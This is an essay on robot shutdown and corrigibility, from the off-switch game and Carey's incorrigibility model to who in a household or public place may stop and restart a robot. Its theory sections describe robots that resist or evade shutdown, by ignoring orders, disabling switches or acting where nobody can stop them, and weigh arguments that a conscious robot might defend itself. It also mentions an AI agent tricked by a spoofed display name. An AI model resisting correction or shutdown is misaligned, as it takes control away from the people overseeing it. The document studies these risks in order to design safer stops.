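The threshold is 0.4 because the robot would be wrong 40% of the time if it acted alone. When a good and a bad outcome have equal stakes, as here, the robot has a reason to wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan would therefore bypass a person who is right 98% of the time, even if the robot's confidence came from a software error.

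Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a more realistic person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to let the robot go ahead as U rises, and P(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices track what is good for her. It shrinks as the robot's best guess moves further from zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where Δ is negative. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

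A robot that had no idea what its owner wanted would always wait, but it would never know which plan to propose, so designers can't simply make the robot more uncertain. The model also covers a single decision, in which the robot can learn only from the person's choice. If it could learn more in another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people reason imperfectly, a robot still leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

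Uncertainty therefore leads a robot to defer to a person only if the robot really is unsure and rates that person's judgement highly enough. A robot built this way would usually let its owner stop it, but in an emergency the owner needs to know that it will stop.

### What an unconditional rule can rest on

In the off-switch game, which is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot learns a person's goals from what the person does. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) modifies the game so that the robot's programming might contain a mistake. The robot works correctly in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot calculates a gain of 54 points for an action that may lose the person 50. The action is this harmful half the time, so the programming mistake and the harmful action coincide in 5% of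 cases.

If the robot is free to decide whether to obey an order to shut down, it ignores the order in that 5% of cases. The expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points, more than the person can hope to gain in all the other cases together. Carey then hard-coded the shutdown command, so the robot stops when told to, whatever it calculates. The person can now recommend a safe option worth 1 point. A working robot takes it, and a faulty one ignores the advice but stops when told to, which earns 0 points. On average the person gains 0.9 points.

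One argument for a rule that a robot must never resist being switched off is that its whole way of weighing things may be faulty. More careful weighing wouldn't fix that, because the fault would affect the weighing too. A small stop module is also easier to check than everything a robot has learned about human wishes. Owners, children and visitors can remember a rule without exceptions, and they don't have to wonder whether the robot currently rates their judgement highly enough to let them switch it off.

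Carey also modelled a loophole in the hard-coded stop. If a faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can stop it, it takes that route and the loss returns. At home, it might leave its riskiest jobs until everyone is out, or always stand with its button against the wall, without ever disobeying a stop. Rewarding the robot for shutting down is a poor remedy, because even a working robot then shuts down and gets nothing done.

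Nate Soares and colleagues listed what a machine must do to accept correction, including not deceiving its programmers and keeping its safety measures in repair. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that no single reward function can meet five such requirements across a class of problems in which the machine can shut down or tamper with its own reward. Developers therefore need to design for stopping separately from the score that the robot tries to maximise for its tasks.

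Some ways of stopping a robot from resisting shutdown can also make it worse at its job. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses software agents trained to be neutral about how long they keep running. In one example, an agent collects coins in a small grid and can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins. A neutral agent picks a short or long game at random, however many coins it misses. The household equivalent would be a cleaning robot that often let its battery run flat halfway through a room because it had no preference for carrying on.

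A better pattern is for a robot to have conditional preferences, which change when someone gives it an instruction. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks but prefers to drop them once he tells it to. A robot with preferences like these would recharge itself and finish cleaning the room, but stop when someone told it to. Thorstad thinks that many machines that care about human wishes would behave this way, and that researchers have yet to show that getting them to shut down before a catastrophe is especially difficult. In a home robot, conditional preferences would complement a hard-coded stop, because the preferences remove the incentive to avoid the button and the stop still works if the developers got the preferences wrong.

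### When the stop itself does harm

As Eide and Holt describe, a robot that halts while lowering a patient may drop her or leave her hanging. Thorstad allows for such cases by defining good shutdown behaviour relative to the circumstances. Non-resistance also allows for them because it lets the robot reach a safe state first, so the robot should finish lowering the patient and then stop.

Reaching a safe state doesn't prevent harm that comes from leaving a task undone. For example, a robot might be carrying an inhaler to a man having an asthma attack when his young daughter, frightened by its speed, tells it to stop. The robot can stop without hurting anyone, but the man still needs his inhaler.

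Programming a robot to refuse shutdown in emergencies could lead to many mistaken refusals, because harmful stops are probably rare and a detector for rare events raises many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 stops would do serious harm. If the robot recognises 9 of them and wrongly suspects an emergency in 1% of the other 9,990, it would refuse about 109 stops, about 100 of them by mistake. The exception would then do more good than harm only if allowing a harmful stop were, on average, more than 11 times as bad as wrongly refusing a stop.

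These numbers are invented, and with an inhaler the ratio could well be higher than 11. But one of the stop commands the robot wrongly refuses could come from a mother whose child is under its wheels. It is better for the robot to stop, hold out the inhaler for someone to take and, if its speaker still works, say that the man needs it. Now and then someone will die whom a disobedient robot would have saved. Where stopping would often cause harm, as with a robot that lifts patients, the hospital should keep trained staff close enough to take over.

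### Confused and malicious people

A manufacturer can protect the toddler in the self-driving car without making the car resist being switched off. It can put the stop control out of the child's reach and give it to a parent or a remote operator. It can also make the car pull over whenever it is told to stop, instead of halting in its lane, so that a mistaken stop only makes the child late.

The objection is more serious with adults. A woman with dementia may stop the robot that is bringing her medicine because she doesn't recognise it. A robot that followed the logic of the off-switch game would estimate how often she is wrong and might conclude that it should carry on. But she can be confused about the day of the week and still know that the robot's grip hurts. The robot should stop. Alerting her carer would not be resisting the stop, so it should do that too, and the carer can bring the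 medicine.

Someone may also stop a robot to do harm. A burglar could switch it off before it calls the police, or a violent husband could disable the robot that helps his wife out of bed. To resist only such people, the robot would need to recognise bad intentions reliably. Someone who hacked or deceived it could turn its resistance against the people it was meant to protect. Those people might then face a moving robot that nobody can stop, which could be worse than a robot that a malicious person has switched off.

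A robot that stands still may be disastrous for the wife. But she could not count on one that resists being switched off either, since her husband may well own it and control its settings. She would be safer with an alarm that works without the robot and someone outside the home to answer it.

### Whether a robot could have interests of its own

In the mid-1990s, Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that didn't function at all. She was astonished by how many well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. Unplugging the robot couldn't have harmed anything in it, so their reaction can't have come from anything it could do. But this case doesn't show that no robot could ever have an interest in staying on.

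*A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that human-like behaviour does not make an AI system conscious, and that anyone who claims such systems suffer has to prove it. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) objects to the debate itself, arguing that speculation about robots' rights draws attention away from people whom automated systems already harm. That is a good reason to put those people first, but it doesn't help settle whether a robot could suffer.

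Bryson argues that builders decide whether robots have interests. A robot can't mind frustration unless someone programs it to find frustration distressing. She therefore says builders should continuously back up a robot's memory elsewhere and mass-produce its body, so that nobody would hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she concludes that people are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

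This works only if builders know which designs could produce a being that suffers. Bales points out in *Against Willing Servitude* that prominent theories trace consciousness to certain ways of processing information, which future AI systems might use. If they do, a company could build a conscious robot without meaning to. Bales acknowledges that the philosopher Parisa Moosavi sees no reason to expect AI systems to have moral status. But Moosavi leaves aside machines with the full range of human mental capacities, which would have the strongest claim to that status.

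*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) includes the objection that a rule against ever harming humans would deny a "true AI" the right to defend itself. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that designing persons to value their own lives lightly "arguably makes things worse, not better". If a robot were a person, his argument might apply to training it never to resist being switched off.

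Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, offer a way to reconcile AI rights with shutdown. They don't think today's language models are persons, but ask what American law should do if some future system were one. They distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system and preserves its memory and state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. Suspension restricts the system's liberty without ending its existence, and the law already restricts human liberty to protect others, for example through quarantine or compulsory psychiatric care. Suspension would be milder than these, since a detained person experiences the confinement and loses part of their life to it, while a suspended machine experiences nothing.

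Alexander and Simon would require regular review of a suspension, because one that never ended would amount to deletion. They would also give the system a representative at the hearing, which could take place after the stop. This answers the point about self-defence fairly well, since people also have a right to self-defence but generally have to submit to a lawful arrest and contest it afterwards. A credible promise of reactivation would also give such a robot less to lose by stopping.

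Their argument concerns dangerous systems and action by the state, so it doesn't settle whether an owner could switch off such a robot just because she was going to bed. If the robot were a person, she might well need a reason, and it is hard to see how she could own it at all. A robot's interests would therefore cast doubt on the "no reasons" condition before they justified any resistance. For the robots now on sale, the practical precaution is to keep shutdown separate from erasing the memory, which takes little effort and doesn't limit the owner's right to stop the robot.

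### When a delay becomes resistance

A robot that puts down a hot pan before it halts is reaching a safe state, while one that first irons another shirt is resisting. In less obvious cases, one can ask whether the robot would make the same movement if its task no longer mattered. It would still put down the pan, because the hot oil would still be dangerous, but it would have no reason to iron the shirt.

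Suppose a nurse presses stop while a robot is moving a patient from her bed to a wheelchair. The bed is four seconds away and the wheelchair twelve, so the robot should return the patient to the bed. If the wheelchair were closer and equally safe, the robot should take her there, even though that would also complete the task. But if it continues past the closer bed because it was instructed to take her to the wheelchair, it is resisting the stop. Eide and Holt would let a robot finish a transfer when its authorisation lapses, but a nurse who presses stop may have seen that the patient is slipping.

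*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (*ARCHES*, 2020), a survey of research problems, calls a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its creators correct it or shut it down. It applies the requirement not to work against a shutdown to cases where safe shutdown procedures are "already designed and ready to execute". For a home robot, this means the manufacturer works out the safe manoeuvres in advance. The robot picks the one that fits its physical situation and starts it at once, whoever gave the order and whatever their reason.

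Each manoeuvre needs a separate timer, as the crouch before a power cut does. Otherwise, a faulty sensor that kept detecting a patient in the robot's arms could prevent it from ever finishing its stop. The right response when the time runs out depends on the load. A robot holding a pan can halt its arms, but one holding a patient should keep still and let a carer lower the patient with a hand-operated release.

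A robot can also delay a stop by what it says. It can tell a nurse what is happening ("Lowering the patient, four seconds"), and it can usefully warn that "the hob is still on" if it is already stopping as it speaks. But if it says "Are you sure? I'm nearly finished", it invites the person to change their mind. A phone app that asks the owner to confirm before it sends the stop command causes the same delay, even if the robot's own software would have stopped it at once.

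## Who in and around a household may stop a robot

If a father stops a robot that is ironing and his wife cancels the stop from her phone, the dispute is between the two of them. The simplest solution would be to give the robot's owner the last word. The owner paid for the robot, probably signed the contract, and may well be the first person an injured visitor sues. Having a single decision-maker also means the household doesn't have to argue while the robot is moving.

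But the owner is often somewhere else. A daughter who gets a robot for her father may live two hours away. If she were the only one who could stop it, he would have to wait for her to answer the phone while it held his wrist. He would also know before she did that it was hurting him. Owning the robot is a good reason for her to choose its tasks or send it back, but not to keep it moving against the wishes of the person it is touching.

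### Four questions about any stop

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that a stop button is only one part of a larger arrangement. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, asks four questions about any machine that someone may need to stop:

1. What can people interrupt, how quickly, and what harm could the stop itself do?
2. Who may interrupt it, and over whose objection?
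3. What evidence justifies interrupting it?
4. Whose knowledge counts in that decision?

An escalator is an easy case because anyone may press the stop button, the danger is visible, and no expertise is needed. Even so, in February 2026 riders near Boston passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can release the gas it was meant to contain, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. On a modern train, a passenger's alarm between stations only alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. Perez's hardest case is an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks by itself. Several companies may each control part of it, and it may work around an attempt to stop it.

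A humanoid at home shares features with all four. It may have a button that anyone can see, but like the plant it needs an orderly shutdown, and part of its software may run on another company's servers. Perez gives the example of an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child, who is best placed to act but has no account and therefore no permission. He proposes that the law require such equipment to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge.

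### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez tested his ideas on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Where their classifications differed, he decided the case himself or applied rules he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

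| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| **Nothing stopped the system** | **972** |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority to require or perform it | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had built the technology | 126 |
| **Something stopped the system** | **241** |
| A company or other private body withdrew it | 76 |
| A public authority ordered a stop | 58 |
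| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical stop inside the system worked | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 80% of the incidents. The figure is similar, at 83%, among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout. But the database is a record of things that went wrong, and it rarely includes cases where a carer stops a robot before it hurts anyone, because these rarely make the news. Perez also doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm is over as a stop. In 2016, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into and bruised a small child, then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as one without a stop.

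The reasons for the missing stops are less certain. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of cases. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed five. His rule was to classify missing stops for deepfakes and similar content as gaps in legal authority, which settled 78 disputed cases. Reversing those alone would lower the share of gaps attributed to legal authority from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on how they were reclassified.

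For physical harms, the pattern is the opposite. Of the 64 cases in which a stop was possible but absent, 51 lacked the technology and only 13 lacked the legal authority. This seems to be the most relevant result for a home robot, but only nine of the 51 cases involved robots. Eighteen involved chatbots, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice, and 15 involved vehicles. Perez had not planned this comparison in advance.

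"Missing technology" can also mean a missing capability rather than a missing button. In the mall case, the robot lacked the ability to detect the child in time. The data therefore support building robots that recognise danger sooner, but can't show how many injuries a button within reach would have prevented.

### What forty sets of rules leave open

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system, but only three of these apply while the system is running: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's AI law. The other four work indirectly, for example by suspending a service or revoking a licence.

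The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but doesn't specify who may order a stop or on what evidence. None of the forty specifies who may authorize a restart. The forty also rely almost entirely on what the companies know and give little weight to what a bystander has seen.

The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so it can't show how well general machinery or product-safety law protects people from robots. Even with a perfect rule about stop buttons, a family would still have to decide who may do what with the robot.

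### The four questions in one household

Suppose a man with early dementia lives alone with a humanoid robot that his daughter leases for him. A carer visits every morning, and the daughter's ten-year-old son comes after school. An employee of the manufacturer steers the robot from another city when it does difficult chores. One afternoon, the robot twists the man's arm while helping him into his cardigan.

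Separate controls stop different parts of the system. The button on the robot halts its arms, the daughter's app can end a remote session, a privacy setting can stop the recording, and the manufacturer can cut off the software service. The father might therefore press the button and still be on camera.

The father and anyone with him may stop the robot. The daughter may stop it from her phone, and the remote operator should stop it at once if the camera shows that something is wrong.

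They need no evidence to stop the robot. Before it is restarted, someone should check that the father's arm is free and the robot is working properly. Taking away his right to give it instructions is more serious, and one confused afternoon would not justify that. In England and Wales, the law presumes that adults can make their own decisions and requires capacity to be assessed separately for each decision, so a diagnosis of dementia doesn't by itself show that he can't instruct the robot.

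Whoever restarts the robot should first ask the person who stopped it, because that person may know something the others don't. The father knows that his arm hurts, the carer knows how far it bends, and the daughter knows the settings. The operator has a recording but may not have seen the arm, and the boy may be the only person who saw everything.

This is one reasonable way to divide the authority:

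| Person | Stop | Restart | Instruct | Change settings | Watch through the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father, who lives with it | yes | yes, except after an injury or fault | yes | his own privacy and daily routine | yes |
| Daughter, owner and operator | yes, also by phone | yes, if she or another adult has checked the room | yes | yes, with his agreement where they affect him | only with his agreement |
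| Visiting carer | yes | yes, during a visit | yes, for his care | no | no |
| Grandchild | yes | only after his own pause | simple tasks, with an adult nearby | no | no |
| Remote operator | yes | only if an adult in the room asks | only in an agreed session | no | only in an agreed session |

Everyone in the table has the same authority to stop the robot, and nobody can cancel anyone else's stop. The daughter's ownership matters most for the settings, but even there she needs her father's agreement before she changes how he lives. How the robot should handle opposite instructions from him and the carer is a separate problem.

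### Stopping open to everyone, restarting to fewer people

The two rights are separate because mistakes in them have different consequences. If the boy stops the robot needlessly, he delays the cardigan, but if someone restarts it too early, it may twist the same arm again. Aviation authorities work in a similar way. In March 2019, they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. In the United States, each aircraft could return to service only after specified repairs.

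Everyone physically present should be able to stop a home robot without a password, because the robot could hurt them and they can stop only the robot in front of them. Anyone who stops it from a distance should have to prove who they are. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over control of its system because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If a home robot accepted a stop from anyone on the internet, one hacker could halt every robot of that model at once.

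People who press the stop button may also not know what depends on the machine's power. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec dealt with a fire on a parked locomotive and left it switched off, as railway instructions directed. That left no running engine to supply the train's air brakes, and the train, which was carrying crude oil, rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. A guest who stops a humanoid robot likewise can't be expected to know whether its legs will hold it up without power, so the manufacturer has to make the stop safe to use for someone who knows nothing about the robot.

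Restricting the right to restart creates a different problem, because it gives power to whoever holds it. If only the daughter could restart the robot, a prank at four o'clock might leave her father without help until she got out of a meeting. The restriction should therefore depend on what happened:

- After a spoken pause, the person who paused the robot may let it continue.
- After an emergency stop, an adult in the room may restart it once they have checked that nobody is in danger.
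- After an injury or a fault, it stays off until the daughter has found out what went wrong, if necessary with the manufacturer's help.

Under the second rule, the daughter can't restart the robot from her office unless someone in the flat has looked at it first. This is inconvenient if her father is alone and unsure what to check, but her phone shows only the robot's camera feeds, which may not show a hand caught behind its elbow.

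### A partner who controls the robot

Suppose instead that a man owns the robot and has the only administrator account. He watches his wife through its cameras from work, orders it to follow her around the house and restarts it whenever she turns it off. Abusive partners already misuse locks, cameras and thermostats they control by phone, as the New York Times reported in 2018. Unlike those devices, a robot can follow someone into another room and grasp objects.

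A button that needs no account lets her stop the robot's arms. If restarting it requires someone in the room, he can't do that from work. He may still be able to watch her, so she also needs a switch or shutter that cuts off the cameras and microphones. None of this helps much when he is home in the evening and can reach the robot himself.

Alerts are a harder problem. If the robot alerts its owner whenever someone stops it, the daughter can check on her father, but the violent husband can learn from the same alert that his wife has defied him. A manufacturer can't know which kind of home a robot is in. It could let the person who lives with the robot choose who receives the alert, and leave out who pressed the button. The father would probably choose his daughter, while the wife might choose a friend or nobody.

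Each adult in the home should also be able to see who has watched through the robot and to end remote viewing. Her husband could use that power against her too, but if either of them can close the camera view and both must agree to open it, the worst he can do with it is keep the view closed.

Using these controls can still be dangerous, because a husband who suddenly can't see into the house may become violent. It is safer for his wife to plan the change with a domestic-violence service first. Manufacturers also need a way to remove an abusive owner from an account without his consent, for example when a court has barred him from the home.

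### A resident who depends on the robot, a child and a guest

Suppose the father needs the robot to help him out of his chair and remind him to take his tablets. The boy stops it and goes home, and nobody notices. The boy should still have the button, since the robot might one day trap his fingers. But a stopped robot can safely keep a low-power alarm running and alert the chosen contact if it has been off for, say, half an hour.

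The family also needs a plan that works without the robot. Perez argues that hospitals and utilities should have to maintain a minimum service when their AI systems stop. At home, the minimum might be a pill dispenser, an alarm the father wears around his neck and a neighbour with a key. If he can't manage an evening with those, he depends too heavily on a machine whose battery may last only four hours. For the same reason, the daughter, as owner, can halt the robot at any moment but should arrange other help before she ends the lease.

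A fine won't help if the boy stops the robot as a game. Fines don't fully prevent pranks on trains either. Perez cites a British rail operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. Hiding the button would be worse. Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it ordered prominent signs only after a rider had died.

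It is better to make the game boring by having the robot stop in the same quiet way every time, without a funny noise or a complaint. The adults can tell the boy to leave it alone or send him to play elsewhere. But the software must not learn to ignore him, because he may have a real reason to stop the robot the eleventh time.

Pressing the stop button may not help a guest who objects to being filmed, because a stopped robot can still record. If the robot keeps moving with its cameras off, it may walk into her. She needs it to leave the room, or to use its cameras only for navigation, without storing or sending the images. The second option protects her while letting the robot stay beside the father if he needs it.

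The owner can't simply agree on the guest's behalf. Ian Stewart, a litigator writing for the insurance publication CLM, points out that guests enter a home without agreeing to anything, and that the United States has about 20 different state privacy frameworks. Illinois, for example, requires written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers such as face scans. Stewart writes that a homeowner's insurance might cover a visitor's injury, but probably not a claim over data the robot collected about her.

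### The remote operator of a 1X NEO

An employee of 1X, the manufacturer, may do a large part of NEO's work in the household. 1X states on its website that "NEO works autonomously by default" (quoted in The NESS, 2025), but its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has acknowledged that "much of the work will be done by teleoperators in the beginning" (DroneXL, 2025).

It is unclear how much NEO can do without human help. The CLM article puts its autonomy at roughly 60–70% but gives no source. According to OODA Loop, 1X plans to deliver the robot by December and has not specified which functions will be autonomous at launch. Sandoval mentions an update in early 2026 that 1X said would reduce human involvement, so the share may change after purchase.

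The owner uses an app to choose chores and book a remote session with a 1X employee. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that the employee can see and hear what NEO does. Sandoval adds that 1X records the process for future training.

1X describes several limits on this access. The owner has to agree to each session, can end it at any time and can close off rooms. The rings of light at NEO's ears change colour while someone is steering. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that software may blur people in the picture and that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says that it doesn't build user profiles from the data or sell it, and that users can opt out of helping to improve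 NEO.

These limits are sensible, but they are the company's own promises and mostly give control to the owner. In the household above, the daughter could agree to a session while her father was getting dressed, and he might not know what the coloured rings meant. Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale on which NEO works better the more data people give it. Here the daughter would decide how much of her father's privacy to give up.

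One remedy is to let a remote session start only when someone in the home presses a control on the robot. The operator then couldn't start a session in an empty home, which would also address a worry that TechRadar found on Reddit, where a user imagined police with a warrant ordering an operator to search a wallet while the owner was out. The scenario is speculative, but a court order might override a promise in the terms of service.

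NEO could then no longer do difficult chores while everyone was at work, which is when many buyers would want it to. A household could reasonably allow such sessions if everyone who lived there agreed. The operator should still never restart a robot that someone in the home has stopped.

### When the manufacturer disables the robot

A manufacturer can also permanently disable a robot remotely, sometimes without meaning to. The Californian company Embodied made Moxie, a small talking robot for children that cost about $800. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because a round of funding had fallen through. Moxie relied on remote servers for its conversations, so the company warned owners that the robot would stop working and that it generally could not offer refunds. Some families then had to help a child cope with the loss.

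The Moxie robots were going to stop working because their maker, Embodied, had run out of money, not because anyone had decided they were dangerous. Embodied later released an update that let owners connect Moxie to OpenMoxie, free software they could run on a home computer. The update helped owners with the technical skill to set it up and showed that a small company can leave its customers a way to keep a robot working.

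A single robot can also be disabled remotely. In 2025, the engineer Harishankar Narayanan described blocking his iLife A11 robot vacuum from sending usage data to its manufacturer's servers. The vacuum worked for a few days and then wouldn't start. A service centre got it running, but it failed again after he took it home. He took it apart and found a log entry for a remote command at the time it had stopped working. He reversed the change the command had made, and the vacuum started.

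This is Narayanan's own account. His log is good evidence that a command from outside disabled the vacuum, but we can't tell from it whether an employee sent the command or a program responded automatically to the missing data. Either way, he had wanted only to stop the data collection, and he lost the use of a vacuum he owned.

Manufacturers need some power to stop robots remotely. If a faulty update made a humanoid grip people too hard, the company should be able to halt every affected robot within minutes. Often, a manufacturer can fix a fault without disabling the product. When the American road-safety regulator had Tesla recall two million cars in 2023, the remedy was a software update, and the cars stayed on the road.

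Perez's conditions for emergency orders by public authorities would suit manufacturers too. Such an order should state its reasons, expire after a short time unless someone shows that it is still necessary, and specify what must happen before the system may run again. The people affected should be able to get a prompt review. A manufacturer could meet these conditions when it shuts down a robot over a safety fault, but not over a customer's refusal to share data, unless the robot needed that data to move safely. After a missed lease payment, a company could stop offering new functions at once, but it should give notice before it disables a robot that someone needs to get out of bed.

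### What buyers can ask for

A buyer can't negotiate the contract for a mass-produced robot line by line, but she can ask questions before she pays and keep the answers in writing. Advertising is a weak substitute for those answers, since 1X's *Pre-Order Terms*, for instance, describe the specifications and performance data on its site as "no more than a general illustration" of the product. The terms may also rule out the use she has in mind. For example, Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) state that Spot, a four-legged robot, is not intended for use in homes or near children.

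The most useful requests concern things she can test or enforce:

- A demonstration of the stop control by someone who has no account, with the Wi-Fi off. The robot should reach a safe state and stay stopped until a person in the room restarts it.
- A list of the functions that still work without the internet, and of those that would disappear if the company closed.
- A minimum number of years of service and security updates, with a commitment to release local software or pay a partial refund if the service ends early.
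- The grounds on which the company may disable the robot remotely, how much notice it gives and how a customer can object.
- A record of every remote session that all adults in the home can see, together with the operator's employer, the country they work from and how long the company keeps the recordings.
- Separate accounts for the adults who live there, and a procedure for removing one of them after a separation or a court order.

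If the seller can't answer the first request in the shop, the buyer should not take the robot home to someone who may need to stop it. Some of the other answers may be disappointing without ruling out a purchase. A vacuum cleaner that stops working when its maker goes bankrupt is a nuisance, but its owner can clean the floor another way. Before the daughter leases a robot to lift her father, she needs to know who will lift him when the service ends.

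## Robots used by public institutions and in public places

When a robot belongs to a hospital, care home, school, police force, city or shop, most of the people near it never agreed to its presence. They usually don't know who runs it, and nobody has told them how to stop it. Some can't leave, such as patients who need treatment and pupils who have to be at school. A daughter who leases a robot for her father can show his carer where the stop button is and tell her son to leave it alone, but a hospital can't do that for everyone who walks through its corridors.

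The people who choose the robot are also further removed from the people it affects. A family can return a robot it dislikes, but in a hospital, managers buy the robot that porters and nurses must work around and patients must live with. Of Perez's four questions about a stop, the hardest here is who may interrupt the robot, because the person in danger is probably someone the robot has not encountered before.

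### A stop control that anyone can reach

The simplest arrangement is to let anybody press the stop button, as on an escalator, but bystanders may not press it. Perez describes the case near Boston mentioned earlier, which happened at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past on the staircase alongside. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

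The riders needed no permission or training to press the button, so allowing anyone to press it does not ensure that someone will. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and this time a fellow rider stopped it. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that she hurt her hand. According to Perez, the escalator stopped after about two minutes.

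Two accidents can't show that the campaign made the difference, especially since the July rescuer was riding just ahead of the woman on the same escalator, while the people who passed in February were on the stairs. But the campaign cost little, and the authority's message was clear. Elevator World's *MBTA escalators incident resulting in man's death sees second mishap* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "any member of the public" can stop an escalator with the red button.

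The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the stop buttons are before they step on. People can't do this with a robot that approaches from behind, so its stop button must look the same as those on every other robot in the building. The button must also be within reach of someone in a wheelchair, generally 38 to 122 cm from the floor under American accessibility standards.

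The opposite risk is that someone stops a robot needlessly or maliciously. An escalator's emergency stop is abrupt enough to throw riders off balance, so escalators also have a "glide stop" for ordinary halts. Legged robots have a similar problem, as described earlier. A malicious stop is also hard to trace when anyone can press the button. Under London's transport byelaws, people can be fined for stopping an escalator except in an emergency, but only if staff catch them.

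A public stop can also fail in a third way, when it works but no one can tell. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, which between stations only alerts the driver. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out onto the track. A similar evacuation happened at Clapham Common in 2023. If a robot's button only alerts a remote operator, the robot should at least announce that the operator has received the alert and say what will happen next.

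### A blocked pavement and an urgent delivery

Suppose a woman in a wheelchair meets a delivery robot on a pavement that a row of bins has narrowed to 1.2 metres. The robot is 60 cm wide and has stopped because it detected her as an obstacle. The remaining 60 cm is too narrow for her chair. Someone on foot would squeeze past or step into the road, but she would need a lowered kerb to reach the road, and there may not be one nearby.

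Emily Ackerman, then a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, wrote in *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019) that a delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed as she was crossing a road in her wheelchair. The university suspended the trial of the robots.

Both of them needed a way to make the robot move; it had already stopped, so a stop button would not have helped. The controls for bystanders on a pavement should therefore include a "make way" button that sends the robot slowly backwards or to one side, and a phone number that reaches someone who can steer it. A prankster could use the button to move the robot down the street, but would have to follow it and keep pressing.

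An immediate alert to the ward can keep the delay short when someone stops a hospital delivery robot, which weakens the apparent case for restricting the stop button. Suppose a robot is taking medicine to a ward 200 metres away at 0.8 metres a second, and a visitor stops it halfway because it is heading for her small son. The robot would have covered the last 100 metres in 125 seconds. If the ward is alerted immediately, a nurse who walks at 1.5 metres a second can fetch the medicine and return in 133 seconds. The patient waits eight seconds longer, plus the time it takes to read the alert and unlock the drawer. Without an alert, the medicine stays in the corridor until someone notices that it hasn't arrived.

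So the hospital can let anyone use the stop button if it sets up the alert and gives nurses a way to open the drawer. If it restricts the button instead, a patient whose foot is under a wheel has to wait for someone with a badge. Ten needless stops a day would add about 22 minutes of walking for the ward's staff, so any trained employee near the robot should be able to check the corridor and restart it. If a delay of a few minutes could kill a patient, a person should carry the medicine from the start.

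### Public incidents in 2026

In early June, a humanoid robot kicked a small child at a public demonstration. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". Ulanoff (2026), in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, calls the kick accidental and says it hit the child's chest. TechRadar, which published his column, files it under Unitree's G1.

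A better stop control would probably not have prevented the kick. The G1 in the Siemens study took up to about a second to stop, and a person also needs time to see the danger and press the button, by which point the kick would be over. If the engineers are right that nothing was broken, the child was standing within range of a robot doing its routine. The precaution against this is a barrier or a marked line beyond the reach of the robot's legs, with someone there to keep children behind it.

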